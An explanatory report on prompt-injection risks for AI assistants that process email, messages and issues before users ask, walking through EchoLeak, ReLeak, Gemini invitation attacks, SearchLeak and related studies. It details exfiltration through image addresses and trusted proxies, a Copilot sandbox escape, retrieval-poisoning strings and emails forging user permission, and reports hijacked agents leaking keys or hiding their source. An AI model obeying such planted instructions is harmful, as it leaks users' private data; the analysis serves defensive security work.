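# Risks of AI systems that process content before any user asks them to

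## How an assistant reads, and what it reads unasked

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model, a system that takes in text and writes more text, to do tasks for a person, such as answering questions, drafting replies, searching files or changing a calendar. Early chatbots did nothing until their user typed something, but many current assistants transcribe voice messages, summarize notifications, pull tasks out of an inbox and sort bug reports before the user asks for anything. Much of that material comes from strangers. With some products, anyone who can email a person can therefore have that person's assistant process text when no user has set a task and nobody is watching the result.

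### The working parts

A language model works on one block of text at a time, called the context window. The window must contain everything the model is to take into account, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the results of earlier steps. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so ordinary software around it assembles the window afresh each time. The window also has a size limit. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that connects to messaging apps, replaces older turns with a summary as the window fills up.

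On its own, a model can only write text. To let it do things, developers give it a list of tools, such as one that searches a mailbox and one that creates a calendar event. The model writes a short structured request for one of them (a tool call), ordinary code carries out the request, and the result goes back into the window for the model's next step. A system that repeats this cycle until a task is finished is an agent. Google's Gemini assistant combines several agents. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how one model plans the steps for the user's request, then hands them to separate agents for Gmail, Calendar, Drive or the user's home devices, each with its own tools.

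A mailbox is usually far too large for a context window, so assistants rely on retrieval, in which software searches the store and places only the best matches in the window. The user's question supplies the search terms, but whoever wrote the stored documents can influence what matches. Security researchers at Aim Labs exploited this in an attack on the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. They filled a hostile email with passages on likely workplace topics, such as staff onboarding and leave of absence, so that an employee's innocent question would retrieve it. The programmer Willison (2025) explains the attack step by step in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

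An assistant's short-term memory is the current session's window, and its long-term memory consists of notes that the software stores outside the model and loads in later sessions. In the January 2026 version of OpenClaw that Zhang and colleagues studied, these notes were plain text files. The user could tell the agent to add an entry, the agent could add one itself, and in some configurations a model chose which parts of an old conversation to keep just before the software condensed it. According to Nassi and colleagues, Gemini's long-term memory draws on facts the user has saved and on the user's files, emails and meetings. Text that a stranger wrote can therefore enter the window months later.

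### Why text can act as an instruction

When the model runs, all of these ingredients form a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Willison regards this as the root of the problem, because the model cannot take the tokens' source into account when it processes them. He compares it to SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a program pastes a visitor's text into a command and that text alters the command. Database programmers reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, but language models have no equivalent. Developers put labels around outside material and train models to disregard instructions inside it. This helps, but the labels are only more text in the same sequence, and models follow them through a learned tendency that no code enforces.

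It would also be hard to say what such a rule should forbid. A useful summary has to depend on what the email contains, and ordinary email is full of instructions that a busy person wants an assistant to pick up, such as "Please reply by Friday." Microsoft ran classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) meant to stop hostile instructions before they reached Copilot's model, but Aim Labs got past them by wording an email as if its instructions were for the human recipient.

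Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. The attacker plants instructions in content that a model will read while working for someone else, and never has to interact with the assistant directly. Nassi and colleagues tested this on Gemini, using only their own accounts. They sent an email or a calendar invitation with instructions in its subject line. When the user later asked Gemini about recent mail or upcoming meetings, a tool fetched the item, the subject line entered the context window, and the model followed the instructions. They demonstrated 14 attack scenarios this way, including deleting calendar events, leaking emails, and opening the windows and switching on the boiler in an apartment. They rated 73% of the threats they analyzed as high to critical risk, based on their scores for impact and likelihood rather than measured success rates. With defenses in place, they rated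 the remaining risk very low to medium. Google told them it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and its own classifiers.

In both the Copilot and Gemini attacks, the user asked a question first. The same boundary is missing when nobody has asked anything, and tracing a single email shows where its absence starts to matter.

### One email in five stages

Suppose a supplier emails someone a PDF invoice and asks in the message for payment by Friday. The recipient's assistant has access to the mailbox.

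When an email arrives, the mail server accepts it, checks the sender, runs a spam filter and files the result. Ordinary code does all this, though the spam filter may contain a trained classifier. That classifier only outputs a score, so it can't carry out instructions in the email.

**Decode.** The PDF travels inside the email as a long string of characters. Parsers turn the message body into readable text and unpack the attachment into words and images. Parsers are ordinary code too, but a voice recording also needs a speech-recognition model to turn the unpacked sound into words. The danger at this stage is a programming error that lets a malformed file give an attacker control of the process that decodes it. Project Zero (2026), Google's team for finding security flaws, demonstrated this with an audio file on a Pixel 9 phone.

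**Index.** Search software now makes the email findable. The simplest index, built by ordinary code, records which messages contain a given word, such as "invoice". A vector index needs a neural network to convert each passage into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so a search for "bill" also finds "invoice". This network outputs only numbers, so it cannot write a reply or call a tool. Some systems also have a language model write a short note about each item, then search the notes. In those systems, the next stage has in effect already begun.

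**Reason.** A language model receives the text of the email in its context window, together with a task such as listing what this person needs to do today. At this point the model can start to treat the line about Friday, or a malicious line in its place, as an instruction. The email's arrival, a clock, a prediction about what the user will want, or a question from the user may have triggered the model.

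**Act.** The model's output may be a line on a screen reminding the user to pay the supplier, or a tool call that drafts a reply or schedules a payment. The model writes the tool call and ordinary code executes it, so that code is the last place where a designer can set a firm limit. For example, in the bug-report workflow in GitHub's *IssueOps* guide, the job that runs the model has only read permission, and a separate step posts at most two of the model's comments. Someone who hijacked that model could get a misleading comment published, but could not use the workflow to change the project's code.

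For decades, spam filters and mail search have carried out the first three stages before a user asks for anything. More recently, the fourth stage, and sometimes the fifth, has also started to happen before the request.

### Features that run unasked

Notification summaries are probably the most familiar case. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27, the phone can condense long or stacked notifications once the user turns the feature on and chooses which apps it covers. A separate setting moves notifications that the phone classifies as urgent to the top of the stack. An arriving notification triggers this processing, and in a messaging app its text comes from whoever wrote the message. The guide's list of new features also says that the Home app can describe what happened in camera footage before the owner watches it, and that a user who calls an airline may see a confirmation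 code that the phone found in Mail.

Inbox digests do the same for a whole mailbox. Gmail's AI Inbox, still in beta, shows suggested to-dos and a list of topics to catch up on. Google's *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox* lists spam, attachments, encrypted mail, and anything outside the "Primary" tab as excluded. These exclusions limit what a stranger can get into the digest, but an ordinary email that reaches the Primary tab is still eligible. Google does not say there how much of the model's work happens before the user opens the view.

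Google is more explicit about its daily briefing. Gemini's Daily Brief draws on email, calendar and past chats. According to Google's *Daily Brief* page, the system generates it once each morning, at a time the user cannot set. Users must first connect their Google apps and turn on Gemini's memory. Google explains in its help pages that the brief then arrives automatically until they switch it off. Google at first limited the feature to paying subscribers but dropped that condition in September 2026, Droid Life reported in *Google Makes Gemini's Daily Brief a Free Feature* (2026). The wider release is gradual and covers users in the United States, according to Android Authority.

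Message transcription is easier to overlook, because the user sees only a button. Project Zero found that Google Messages transcribes incoming audio before the user touches the message, although Google's instructions to open the chat and tap "View transcript" suggest that this happens on request. Project Zero also found that on the Pixel 9 a second process decodes the same audio, apparently to make messages searchable.

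A user can set up a scheduled agent check once, and the agent will run it later. For example, a ChatGPT user can type "Let me know when my package is delivered", and ChatGPT will set up an hourly check of the user's Gmail. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* also covers tasks that start when there is a new Gmail message, Slack post or activity on a GitHub pull request (a proposed change to code), up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day. If a task reaches an action that needs approval, such as sending a message, it pauses until the user has reviewed the action. Connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature, however, may create a weekly update that the user never set up. OpenClaw also has a scheduled run, called the heartbeat, which happens every 30 minutes by default, but it now checks the inbox only if the user adds that check, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documentation.

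In software development, agents can automatically sort issues, which are bug reports or feature requests filed with a project. On a public project, nearly anyone can file one. When a new issue opens, the agent in GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) analyzes it, looks through the code and other issues, posts a comment and applies labels. GitHub calls this the "hello world" of such automation, meaning the usual first exercise. In a preview that GitHub (2026) opened in July, agents can also close issues and assign them to people, and the system holds actions in which the agent has low confidence until a person approves them. GitHub warns that these approvals are "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues can apply a change directly instead of suggesting it.

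### Why makers build them

Most of the makers' explanations concern users' attention. OpenAI made the fullest case in *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), which announced a daily research digest. It argued that an assistant that only answers questions is limited by what its user knows to ask for and always leaves the next step to the user. OpenAI later announced that it was retiring Pulse and directed its users to scheduled tasks. It still favored unasked work, but wrote in its *ChatGPT Pulse* notice that such features are most useful when users can steer them. In *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, Google says that AI Inbox filters out clutter so that people can concentrate on what matters.

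This reasoning is hard to dispute for alerts. Apple's example of a message worth interrupting someone for is a text about an early pickup from daycare. A parent who doesn't know the text exists can't ask about it, so something has to judge its importance before anyone asks. Issue sorting has a similar justification. GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) says that when nobody labels new issues, they pile up, search gets worse, and the right engineer hears about a bug weeks late.

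Search is a reason to decode and index content before the user asks, but not by itself a reason to run a language model with tools on it. Software can find a word in a voice message only after the message has been transcribed, and Project Zero notes that efficient analysis often means decoding media before the user opens the message.

Shorter waits are the weakest of the three reasons. Preparing a transcript or summary before the user opens a message saves them a short wait, but the system has to process every message, including those the user would have deleted unread.

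## What counts as processing before a request

Pre-request processing is work on content before the user has made a request that calls for that content. A phone does this when it transcribes a voice message before its owner has opened the chat. Other cases are harder to classify. Journalists and security companies have described several attacks on assistants as if they happened in the background, although the model did nothing until its user asked a question. Telling such cases apart requires looking at the trigger, the event that started the run.

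### What can start a run

Processing counts as pre-request if it starts before a user asks for anything. The most direct trigger is arriving content, such as an email, a voice message or a bug report, which lets the sender choose when the software starts work. In the Clinejection attack, for example, a newly filed issue set off a project's bug-sorting agent. Other runs start on a schedule, such as Gemini's morning brief and OpenClaw's heartbeat, which Zhang and colleagues studied as a way for outside text to reach an agent's memory. A system can also act on a prediction about its user. For instance, an assistant might expect a question about the ten o'clock meeting and fetch the attached documents ten minutes early.

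A run that starts with a user's request does not count, even if the request is about something else and the system comes across a hostile item while answering it. The user may not know that the item exists, but they have set a task and are usually waiting for the result, and the attacker can't choose when the run happens.

Users can make requests without typing, for example by tapping a "summarize" button on an email thread. Opening a page that shows a digest is a borderline case. The user triggers the processing if the model starts work when the page opens, but if the digest is already there, a schedule or the arrival of mail triggered it. Gmail's AI Inbox could work either way.

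A standing instruction, which a user gives once in advance, is harder to classify. "Sort my incoming mail" covers messages that nobody has written yet. An arriving message triggers each run, so the run counts as pre-request processing, although the instruction sets its purpose.

One email can also be processed several times, with different triggers. Search software may index it on arrival, and a language model may read it three weeks later to answer a user's question. An attack can therefore involve some pre-request processing without depending on it.

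### Why "zero-click" means something else

Security researchers call an attack zero-click if the victim does not have to act on the hostile item, for example by opening an email, following a link in it or approving anything. The term does not specify what starts the software, so a zero-click attack may still require the victim to use the assistant in the normal way.

The Pixel 9 exploit was zero-click and also relied on pre-request processing, because the phone decoded a hostile audio message on arrival, without any action by its owner. But either can occur without the other. Suppose someone accepts a folder shared by a stranger, and a scheduled briefing summarizes its contents the next morning. This is pre-request processing because a schedule started the model, but an attack by this route would not be zero-click, because the victim had to accept the folder. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft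 365 Copilot, is zero-click because the victim never touches the email, but it does not rely on pre-request processing, because nothing leaks until the victim asks Copilot a question.

### EchoLeak, step by step

Aim Labs found EchoLeak in January 2025, and the public catalogue of security flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak* from Aim Labs' disclosure. In their account, the attacker can't use Copilot, which is limited to signed-in employees, but can email one of them. The email is plain text with no malicious attachment, so the mail system delivers it, and it stays in the employee's mailbox. Reddy and Gujral assume only that the employee will at least occasionally use Copilot, for example to summarize recent mail or find information about a project.

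When the employee asks a question, Copilot searches the mail and files that person can open, and the attack works only if the hostile email is among the matches. To make a match more likely, an attacker can pack the email with likely topics, which Aim Labs calls "RAG spraying" (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation). According to the security company Checkmarx, an attacker can also spread the topics over many emails. Once retrieved, the stranger's text is in the same context window as the company's confidential material. Reddy and Gujral treat this as a failure in its own right because it breaks the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs.

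The email got past Microsoft's classifier because its wording addressed a human reader. It also told Copilot not to mention the email, so an employee who saw a strange answer would have had nothing pointing to its source. Reddy and Gujral say the only visible trace would have looked like a broken link or image.

The attacker still needed to move the private data somewhere they could read it, a step called exfiltration. Copilot could not send email on its own, so the data had to leave through its answer. A web address can carry data out because a browser requesting it sends the server the whole address, including anything added at the end. The planted instructions had Copilot write a link to the attacker's server with the confidential data in the address. Copilot's output filter removed outside links in the common format, where the address is right next to the link text, but did not recognize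 a variant that puts the address on a separate line. At this stage, the employee would still have had to click the link.

Browsers load images without waiting for a click, so Aim Labs had Copilot present the address as an image. The page also had a content security policy, a list of the sites from which it could load material. The attacker's server was not on the list, but Microsoft Teams was, and Teams had a preview service that would fetch any address it received. The browser requested the image from Teams, which passed the request, with the data in it, to the attacker's server.

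In this sequence, the employee's question starts the model. The earlier steps, delivery and indexing, did not follow the attacker's instructions. The attack would probably have worked just as well if Copilot had searched the mailbox afresh for every question instead of using an index built in advance. A rule that kept the model away from all mail until the user asked for something would not have stopped the attack either, because the user had asked. A limit on which content a question brings into the context window, or on where an answer can send data, could have helped.

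Microsoft began repairs in the spring and completed the fix on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the flaw became public. Reddy and Gujral report no evidence that anyone used it in a real attack. Aim Labs presented EchoLeak as a new kind of flaw, an "LLM Scope Violation". Willison disagreed, calling it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He calls the combination behind them the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. EchoLeak fits this description well. The trigger is easy to overlook because all three conditions can hold whether a user, a timer or an incoming message starts the model.

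### ReLeak, eighteen months later

Cato Networks bought Aim Labs' parent company in September 2025, and the team became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026 it published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). All three begin like EchoLeak but differ in how the data gets out. An email with hidden instructions lies unread in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question and retrieval brings the email into the context window. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) states that Copilot processes the instructions only when the user's request leads it to that email.

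*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of them, in which Copilot put confidential information into an image address, the browser loaded the image, and Microsoft's Bing service fetched it from the attacker's server, as Teams had done in EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-124115, on 15 November.

Another attack uses Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Copilot saved a file containing a link with confidential data in its address, and Microsoft's background software later followed the link. In tests, the data leaked one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file, according to Antipov's *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (2026; Russian for "You don't even need to open the email"). Microsoft fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-124132, on 11 November.

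The most direct attack used the code interpreter, which lets Copilot write and run Python programs in an isolated environment called a sandbox. Antipov notes that Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic goes in or out of the sandbox. The researchers broke the isolation and sent data straight to an outside server. Microsoft fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-78501, on 17 September. It scores 8.6 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, up from an initial 7.4.

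The attack through saved files is the hardest of the three to classify because it involves two runs. A user's question started the first, in which the model read the hostile email and wrote the file. The file's appearance started the second, in which background software fetched the link without being asked. The second run is pre-request processing by the definition used here, but in the accounts by Faisal and Antipov it involves only software that handles stored files, not a language model. The model had already gone wrong in the first run, while answering the user's question. The background software then sent the data out after the employee had stopped watching.

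This delay matters to anyone investigating such a leak. Nexo Causal, which covers digital forensics, recommends matching the incoming email, the user's request and the outgoing connection to reconstruct the data's path. With the saved file, the outgoing connection can come several minutes after the chat, and from Microsoft's servers instead of the employee's browser.

Microsoft's fixes after EchoLeak closed particular routes for getting data out of Copilot, but by the time of ReLeak, Copilot had gained abilities that opened others, such as writing files and running code. Attackers could also still get instructions into Copilot. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot would not carry out blunt commands from an email, but that instructions resembling legitimate requests still got through Microsoft's filter. Faisal quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been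 made."

The team had also changed how it looked for flaws. Antipov reports that AI agents, under human direction, generated test scenarios, analyzed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. A filter that blocks one wording gives little protection against an attacker who can try many more with little effort, and this kind of automation makes that easier.

Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August. One repair took weeks, and the others took around three months. Cato knew of no affected customers when it published. Companies can also use the code interpreter in agents they build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw extended to those agents.

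### Poisoned invitations to Gemini

Gemini shows the same pattern in a consumer product. Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Gemini's web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant, using calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. Each attack took effect only after the user asked about mail, meetings or files.

Two of the researchers' five classes of threat are "Automatic Agent Invocation" and "Automatic App Invocation". "Automatic" here refers to what happens after the user's question, when the hijacked assistant starts another agent or opens an app such as Zoom without the user telling it to. It does not mean that Gemini read the invitation on arrival.

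Their risk ratings distinguish only slightly between the two situations. Each threat's likelihood score is the average of six marks between 0 and 3, for the equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and user interaction that an attack needs. For user interaction, an attack scores 3 if the victim does nothing, 2 if it needs a common action, such as asking about recent emails, and 1 if it needs a rarer one, such as asking about recent documents. An application that ran a model on every invitation as it arrived would expose its users to attacks that score 3 for user interaction.

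Whether the victim has to ask a question first hardly changes the score. Take an attack that can happen at any time and needs a laptop, little skill, the victim's email address and less than a day of preparation. It averages 2.67 if the victim has to ask about recent mail and 2.83 if the victim does nothing. Both count as "very likely", a band that starts at 2.4. This is fair for someone who consults Gemini every morning, since they will soon ask anyway. But the score doesn't show which defenses are available. A designer can compare a hijacked model's actions with the user's question only if the user has asked one.

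The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. Its later statement called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had carried out the attacks and filmed them. Google also wrote that it had tested its new defenses extensively and deployed them before publication. The confirmations, link handling and classifiers act on the model's inputs or the actions it attempts, but they don't change when the model runs.

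### When the victim clicks

The one-click attacks on Copilot are almost the reverse of EchoLeak. In SearchLeak, which Varonis Threat Labs discovered, the victim follows a link to a genuine Microsoft page. The link's address contains the attacker's prompt, which Copilot Search runs when the page loads, as though the user had typed it. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, lists email messages, meeting details and one-time sign-in codes among the data at risk. ThaiCERT warns in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) that tools that screen for phishing may not catch the link because it points to a Microsoft domain.

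The rest of the attack resembles EchoLeak's final steps. According to *New attack turned Microsoft 365 Copilot into 1-click data theft tool*, Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and produced an answer with stolen data in an image address. Bing's "Search by Image" feature then fetched that address, which the content security policy allowed because it listed Bing as trusted. SearchLeak became public in June 2026. Cato reported another leak through Bing to Microsoft that summer, and Antipov points out that this newer attack, unlike SearchLeak, did not require a click.

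SearchLeak is hard to fit into a list of triggers because the software receives a request that the user never made, so it is best classed as a forged request. It is not pre-request processing, because nothing runs until the victim acts, and it is not zero-click, because that act is a click on the hostile item. A defense against EchoLeak could at least have compared Copilot's behavior with the user's real question. The same check would not catch SearchLeak, because the attacker supplied the question and Copilot did exactly what was requested.

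Official records differ on how much the victim contributes. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) marks user interaction as required for SearchLeak and gives a score of 6.5. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) marks it as "None" and gives 7.5. The ratings are otherwise identical, so this field accounts for the one-point difference. Someone who took the second entry at face value would conclude that SearchLeak needed no click. A reader could not tell from either value what started the model.

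Varonis has found other attacks that begin with a link. Cloud Security Alliance's *Reprompt* describes one in which a single click starts a session and the attacker's server supplies all further commands, so nobody can tell from the opening prompt what data the attacker is after. The article contrasts Reprompt with EchoLeak because Reprompt needs no prompt from the user, which implies that EchoLeak does. CoSnitch, which Microsoft patched in August 2026, combined malicious links with false entries in Copilot's memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*.

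ChatMate requires a different action from the victim. In *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, Lahav (2026) presents a scenario in which a user asks Copilot about a document that is itself hostile. This opens a channel through which the attacker can send further prompts, read the replies and decide what to ask next. The user requested none of those later steps, but the session began with a request about that document, so ChatMate is even further from pre-request processing than EchoLeak is.

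### The cases compared

The cases in the last three rows of the table count as pre-request processing from the start, but in the ReLeak attack through saved files, only the final fetch counts as pre-request processing.

| Case | Trigger | What reads the hostile content | What the user does | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | User's question, usually on another subject | Copilot's model | Asks the question | Data leaves through an image and Teams |
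| ReLeak, image | User's question | Copilot's model | Asks the question | Data leaves through an image and Bing |
| ReLeak, saved file | User's question, then the appearance of a new file | Copilot's model, then file-handling software | Asks the question; need not open the file | Data leaves minutes after the chat |
| ReLeak, code | User's question | Copilot's model | Asks the question | A program sends data straight out |
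| Gemini invitations | User's question about mail, meetings or files | Gemini's models | Asks the question | Leaked mail, deleted events, opened windows |
| SearchLeak | Forged request when a page loads | Copilot Search | Clicks a link | Mail, files and sign-in codes leave |
| ChatMate | User's question about the hostile document | Copilot's model | Asks about the document | Attacker steers the session |
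| Pixel 9 exploit | Arriving audio message | Audio decoder (ordinary code) | Nothing | Attacker controls the decoding process |
| Clinejection | Newly filed issue | Bug-sorting agent | Nothing | Agent runs commands the attacker chose |
| Heartbeat study | Clock | OpenClaw agent | Nothing | Outside text enters the agent's memory |

EchoLeak is the case that writers most often get wrong. The attack depends on an employee asking Copilot a question, so it is not pre-request processing. The United Nations University's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* leaves out that question and opens with a malicious email landing in an inbox and company data already flowing to the attacker before anyone has done anything. The technology site BornCity writes that data can leak "in the background" once Copilot processes the content. The employee does notice nothing, but the phrase is easy to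 read as a claim that Copilot processes mail on its own. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* comes closer with "without relying on specific user behavior", since almost any question on a suitable topic would trigger the leak.

Even careful accounts can describe an attack as needing no user action when it depends on a user's request. Reddy and Gujral write in their summary that EchoLeak worked "without user interaction", but their diagram of the attack shows the user asking Copilot for information. Coverage of ReLeak has begun to repeat the mistake. Faisal's article opens by saying that the assistant leaks data "all by itself", but explains a few paragraphs later that the victim first has to ask it something.

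## What a user's request contributes to safety

A user's request provides some protection that a run started without one lacks, but it doesn't guarantee safety. EchoLeak worked even though the employee had asked Copilot a question. In the supplier's invoice example, suppose the recipient asks, "When does the supplier want the money?" The question points the assistant to one email out of thousands. It also sets a task, finding a date, so a payment or a forwarded file would be out of place. The recipient is waiting for the answer and may notice if it looks odd, and is there to approve any further action the assistant proposes, such as scheduling the payment.

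A user's request can act as a safeguard because it selects the content, states a task, means a person is there to see the result, and creates a chance for approval. An assistant that processes an inbox without being asked has none of these protections unless its designer has built in substitutes. All four are weaker in practice than they sound, though some are more reliable than others.

### Fewer messages reach the model

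An attack can fail because the model reads the planted instructions and doesn't follow them, or because it never reads them. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) counts these outcomes separately in a small test of GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. Attacks succeeded 60% of the time when the instructions appeared at the agent's first step, and never when they appeared at its fifth.

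A user's requests can reduce the risk of hijacking by limiting how many hostile messages the model reads. Suppose an attacker sends 200 hostile messages, and each has an independent 1% chance of hijacking the model if the model reads it. If the model reads all 200, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the user's requests bring only 10 of the messages into the context window, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.

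A 1% success rate for prompt injections is realistic. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model. The participants could see the whole conversation, unlike a stranger sending an email.

Some assistants may resist such attacks better. Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract a secret from his OpenClaw assistant by emailing it. The assistant had explicit rules against revealing credentials in response to an email, and all of the about 6,000 attempts failed. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate could still be as high as 0.05%, at 95% confidence. The outcome surprised Willison, but he still advises against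 relying on such resistance where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

| Chance that one message succeeds when read | At least one success, 10 read | At least one success, 200 read |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 87% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% |

Reading fewer messages lowers the risk in every row of the table, but a weak model still has a 59% chance of falling for at least one message even when it reads only ten.

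The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. If the attacker sends one text 200 times and the model always reacts to it in the same way, every copy works or none does, and the risk is 1% however many the model reads. Real attacks fall between these two cases. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports tests of a small open model in which repeated attempts were close to independent. The estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts was 99.6%, or 93.6% if the attacker kept resending one prompt. That model was far easier to hijack than current ones, but the comparison suggests that attackers gain by varying their wording.

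The calculation also leaves out the attacker's influence over which ten messages the assistant reads. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested this on 11 standard search collections. Ordinary hostile text never appeared among the top results for natural questions. When the researchers added a short string of words, chosen by repeatedly querying the model that turns text into vectors for the search, the hostile text came up almost every time, at a cost of as little as $0.21 per targeted question. In one test, the user asked for a summary of emails on a common subject, and a single hostile email got agents running on GPT-4o to leak login keys in over 80% of trials.

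Attackers can narrow the gap between an assistant that retrieves ten messages and one that reads everything by writing messages that match likely searches. Repeated use narrows it further. If an inbox holds 200 hostile messages, twenty questions that each retrieve ten new ones expose the model to all of them. But the attacker still has to guess what the user will ask about, which Chang and colleagues consider the main bottleneck for these attacks. An assistant that reads every message on arrival removes that obstacle.

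Some requests place almost no limit on what an agent reads. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its AI model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize their inbox. An attacker can send one hostile email to a thousand people whose agents do this, and at a 1% success rate it would hijack about ten of those agents. The exposure is the same whether a user asks for the summary every morning or a timer starts it.

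### A task to compare actions with

A stated task makes some hijackings easy to detect because the agent's actions don't match it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one that the company's own automated attacker found in its browser agent. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, but while working on it the agent read a hostile email and sent the user's CEO a resignation letter instead. Even a simple check against the request could have caught this. If the agent had been going through the inbox without a request, there would have been no stated task to compare the letter with.

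A user's request helps a safety check only if it is reasonably specific. OpenAI advises users against instructions like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", even though its agents check with the user before sensitive actions. In another example, a busy user asks an agent to respond to the emails that came in overnight, and OpenAI warns that an attacker's email could lead the agent to find and share bank statements. Answering an email can involve sending a document, so the action would not look out of place, and a request this broad would help a safety check little more than having no request.

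*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) explains why checking an agent's actions requires knowing what the user wanted. It starts from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and the conditions for sharing it. A doctor may send test results to a specialist, for example, but not to the patient's employer. The paper applies the same test to an agent's actions, where the conditions include the authority the user has given the agent. A request is the most direct evidence of that authority.

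One study used 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one version the sender claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, and in the other, that an automated reply would be fine. Two classifiers for detecting injections saw only the emails and scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The emails contained none of the usual attack phrases, and nothing in them showed whether the claimed permission was real.

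The researchers then gave the emails to Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, with a user request that allowed either replies or only reading. When the request allowed replies, the model sent one in over 97% of cases. When it allowed only reading, the model should never have replied, but it did so in 54.0% of cases if the email claimed permission and 49.8% if it didn't. Limiting the request to reading greatly reduced replies but fell far short of preventing them. A version of the model with extra training against injections did worse, replying in 88.2% and 85.1% of the read-only cases, respectively.

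### Emails that supply their own permission

These emails, as first written, succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, in only one of 150 scenarios with read-only requests (0.67%). The researchers then had a second instance of Sonnet 4.6 play the attacker and rewrite each email in up to three separate series of 15 attempts, with feedback after every failure. This raised the success rate to 96.7%, and the first rewrite alone worked in 61.4% of cases. The assistant most often failed to identify who had said what. The email quoted a forged earlier message in which the user gave permission, and the assistant took it for the user's own words.

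The attacker in this test could see the assistant's instructions and learn from its replies. A stranger usually can't, but can practice on a different model. The most effective emails written against Sonnet 4.6 also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases, on GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

The user's real request was in the context window every time, and it did not authorize the assistant to send anything. A request therefore gives more protection if something other than the model that read the email enforces it, or if the assistant plans from the request alone before reading anything untrusted.

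The word "always" in the paper's title refers to an impossibility argument. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The approval may be real or made up by an attacker, but the agent sees exactly the same evidence either way, so it must pay with the same probability *p* in both cases. Its chance of paying the attacker is then *p*, and its chance of refusing an honest colleague is 1 − *p*. These add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more, whatever the agent's policy.

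The proof covers only cases that the agent can't tell apart, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it doesn't show every system has such cases, so the paper's title overstates the theorem. The agent can resolve the doubt by checking a cryptographic proof of the sender's identity, consulting the company's records or asking the user.

An unattended assistant lacks the last of these. The researchers had instructed their test assistant to act without asking the user whether to send, so in this respect the results apply to an agent with nobody to consult. An agent that also has no request is worse off, because it has less evidence about what its user wants. It can still refuse to send or pay anything, which sets *p* to zero. This means refusing honest senders too, but the harm is modest if nobody is waiting and the supplier gets a reply at noon instead of six in the morning.

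### Someone waiting for the answer

A user who has just asked an AI system to set an out-of-office reply can notice that it never appeared, and one who has just asked for a summary can notice that it mentions a supplier they have never heard of. If the system instead prepares a briefing before dawn, any harm may be hours old by the time the user reads it.

However, attackers can plan for an attentive user. The competition counted an attack as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also passed a test of concealment, and attackers managed this against every model. Dziemian (2026) writes that they could hijack an agent without the user noticing. EchoLeak's email contained an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email, and one of the ReLeak attacks sent data out after the chat had ended. Users are also unlikely to check the sources behind an answer that looks normal,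 since most people ask for a summary so that they don't have to read the emails.

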